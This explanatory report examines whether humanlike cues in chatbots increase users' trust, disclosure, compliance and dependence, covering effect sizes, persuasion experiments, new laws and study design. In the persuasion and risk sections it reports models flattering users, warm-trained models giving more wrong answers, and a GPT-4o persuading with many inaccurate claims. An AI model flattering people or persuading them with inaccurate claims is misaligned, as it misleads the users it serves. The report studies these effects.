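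A *d* is hard to picture, but the normal curve converts it into a share of users. Suppose people vary in how inclined they are to comply, in a bell-shaped pattern, and everyone above some threshold says yes. A cue that shifts the whole curve by *d* changes the share as follows:

new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old share) + *d*)

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of people below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The table applies the formula to a million users who each receive one request.

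| Comply with the plain version | With *d* = 0.1 | With *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% (40,000 more people) | 58% (79,000 more) |
| 10% | 12% (19,000 more) | 14% (40,000 more) |
| 1% | 1.3% (3,000 more) | 1.7% (7,000 more) |

An effect that psychologists would call negligible can matter a great deal if the request is dangerous. If 1% of users would stop taking a medicine on a plain chatbot's advice, humanlike cues with an effect of *d* = 0.1 would lead about 3,000 more people per million users to stop. A company can also change a chatbot's manner for all its users at once, at almost no cost.

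But a large number of users doesn't make the effect more likely to exist. The plausible range for compliance includes −0.1, which at a baseline of 10% would mean about 16,000 fewer people complying. An argument from scale needs evidence that the average effect is above zero, and for most cues there is no such evidence.

A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a cue has an effect of 1.0 on 2% of users, perhaps the loneliest, and none on the rest. The average effect is 0.02, and an experiment would need nearly 40,000 people per group to detect it. If 10% of users comply without the cue, compliance in the affected group would rise to about 39%, so about 5,800 more people would comply per million users. If the cue instead had an effect of 0.02 on every user, only about 3,500 more would comply. Researchers can look for such a group with a much smaller experiment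 by recruiting the people they expect to be vulnerable.

### Cues and substance in persuasion

A risk argument also needs to compare humanlike cues with other ways an AI influences people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to language models about political issues. The researchers instructed the models to change people's minds using different strategies, and measured participants' agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale.

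| Comparison | Difference in persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction to persuade, against no persuasive conversation | 8.3 points | – |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, against the basic instruction | 2.3 points | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Next-best strategy, against the basic instruction | 1.4 points | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Personalised to the user, against not personalised | 0.4 points | 0.2 to 0.6 |

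Assuming opinions had a standard deviation of about 25 points, the basic conversation had an effect size (*d*) of about 0.33 and personalisation had one of about 0.02. Two other strategies did worse than the basic instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens without judgement and swaps personal stories. It is perhaps the closest of the eight strategies to a humanlike manner.

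This is only indirect evidence about humanlike cues, because none of the comparisons kept the arguments the same while changing a name, a voice or the warmth of the wording. Conversations, which people associate with other people, were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. But a conversation also lets the model answer objections and present more evidence, so its advantage may not come from seeming human.

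The number of factual claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned strategies rather than numbers of claims, so something else that accompanied the claims, such as a more confident tone, may have contributed.

Persuasion by information is not necessarily honest either. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods had an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims. People apparently responded to what looked like evidence, whether or not it was true.

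A human identity does not seem necessary for this kind of influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Some may have assumed that the AI was a person, so the result doesn't show that labeling the partner as a person or an AI makes no difference.

Changing opinions is also easier than changing what people do with their money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither adviser changed the donations. With roughly 140 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.2. It still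 shows that preferring an adviser can have little effect on a decision.

### Testing the four risk arguments

The more harm a risk argument claims, the larger the effect it needs. If half of users would follow a plain chatbot's bad advice, humanlike cues need an effect of only *d* = 0.025 to make one more person in every 100 follow it, and 0.25 to make ten more do so. If only 10% would follow the plain chatbot's advice, the required effects are about 0.055 and 0.44.

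The larger effects are outside the plausible ranges for trust, disclosure and compliance, at least on average and in short use. The smaller effects are well within those ranges, but an experiment would need about 15,000 to 39,000 people per group to detect an effect on one extra person in 100. Current experiments therefore can neither confirm nor refute the claim that cues slightly raise the risk for millions of people.

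The best evidence that a friendly manner leads people to accept wrong answers is Liao and Sundar's experiment, in which a conversational style made false health information more credible. Even a modest effect would be enough to argue that the style makes people believe false advice, but no large experiment has shown that it makes them act on it. A stronger basis for the argument, which doesn't depend on how users react to cues, is that training models to be warm made them wrong 7.43 percentage points more often. Fixing that problem would remove most of the demonstrated harm without making the chatbot any colder.

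If 10% of users would otherwise reveal a sensitive fact, a *d* of 0.1 would raise that to about 12%. The four-week trial found an effect of about that size, but only on users' stated comfort with sharing. Their comfort averaged 68 out of 100 and was high with every version of the chatbot. Most of the privacy risk would therefore remain even if every chatbot were formal. The risk depends more on what the company stores, who can read it and whether users know this.

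**Manipulation.** A plain instruction to persuade already lets an AI shift people's political opinions by about 8 points, so an operator doesn't need humanlike cues to change them. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Cues could still matter by getting people to talk to the system at all. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may not choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey. In the first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 80% of participants said they would prefer a more humanlike AI than the one they had just used. If a more humanlike design makes people talk for longer, it could expose them to more persuasion without making any single argument more convincing. In the steering trial, though, most of the engagement advantage faded within a month, so this effect might fade too.

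Fraud is a partial exception, because a realistic voice can help a caller pass as a bank clerk, even if the same voice has little effect on people who know it is artificial.

The argument about dependence relies on humanlike behaviour more than the others do, since people are unlikely to become attached to a system that seems like a calculator. The steering trial found sizeable effects on feelings of friendship (*d* of about 0.5) and almost none on emotional health. But the argument mainly concerns a small minority of users. If a cue doubled the share of users with a serious problem from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 people per group to detect it reliably, more than the whole trial had. In the year before the trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 4% did so daily, so even a rare harm could affect many people. Some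 dependence might arise without humanlike cues, because a plain chatbot is available at any hour and may still flatter its users.

### Rules that assume humanlike design is harmful

Some governments already regulate humanlike AI. China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, ban companion services from inducing emotional dependence, prohibit virtual partners for minors and require providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). In the United States, California's first companion chatbot law has been in force since January 2026 and requires disclosure when a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. California added time limits for minors in September (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Similar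 laws in Oregon and Washington start on 1 January 2027, and Washington's will also forbid chatbots to claim to be human (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). New York's governor signed a law that goes further on 28 October (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). From January 2027, it will ban chatbots from flattering minors or suggesting to them that they are human, are alive or feel human emotions (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). China and New York both exempt customer service, so a bank's chatbot could still have a human name if it dealt only with banking.

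The evidence supports some of these restrictions better than others. Flattery has clear effects on what adults believe about their own behaviour, which supports a ban on it. An early version of the New York State Senate's bill *S. 9051* would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I", "my" or "me", but the final text dropped that rule. The experiment with 2,165 people found no overall effect of "I" on trust, although it tested the word only in an opening phrase.

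Telling people they are talking to a machine may not protect them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human", others saw warnings about flattery, and a control group saw no banner. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI may still be worthwhile because people have an interest in knowing what they are talking to.

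These experiments tested adults, so they provide only weak evidence for designing laws for children. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. This is concerning, but a survey can't show whether humanlike cues caused the preference. Lawmakers can reasonably act before the evidence is complete, particularly when the burden on users is low.

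### How to settle a disputed claim

To test the claim that a friendly manner makes people follow wrong advice, researchers would first choose a smallest effect of interest, the smallest that would change a decision about the product or the law. If half of people would follow the plain version's wrong advice, and the smallest increase that matters is four more people in every 100, that effect is a *d* of 0.1.

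The sample must be large enough both to detect this effect and to rule it out. A non-significant result doesn't rule the effect out, because the study may have been too small. To rule out an effect of 0.1, researchers can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect of interest if the true effect is that size, and for an 80% chance of ruling it out if the true effect is zero.

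| Smallest effect of interest | People per group to detect it | People per group to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 430 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,710 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 6,850 |

These numbers apply to a graded outcome, such as how far people move towards the advice, averaged over several questions. An experiment that records a single yes-or-no decision would need around 1.6 times as many people.

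Participants would see the same answers, half of them wrong, in either a plain or a friendly version, and would earn money for accuracy. Independent raters would first check that the two versions contain the same facts and sound equally certain. The main outcome would be how far participants moved towards the wrong advice. Comparing this with how far they moved towards the correct advice would show whether the friendly manner had made them follow all advice more closely.

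The preregistered plan should say how to read the result. If the whole interval is above 0.1, the friendly manner has an effect large enough to matter. If the interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1, any average effect is too small to matter by the standard the researchers set. If the interval crosses 0.1, the claim is unresolved, and the researchers should recruit more participants rather than search for countries or age groups in which the effect appears.

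Testing whether lonely people are more susceptible would require defining loneliness beforehand and recruiting enough lonely participants. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effects on lonely and other users would take about 12,600 people in total, four times as many as detecting an average effect of that size. Detecting a difference of 0.4 would take about 800.
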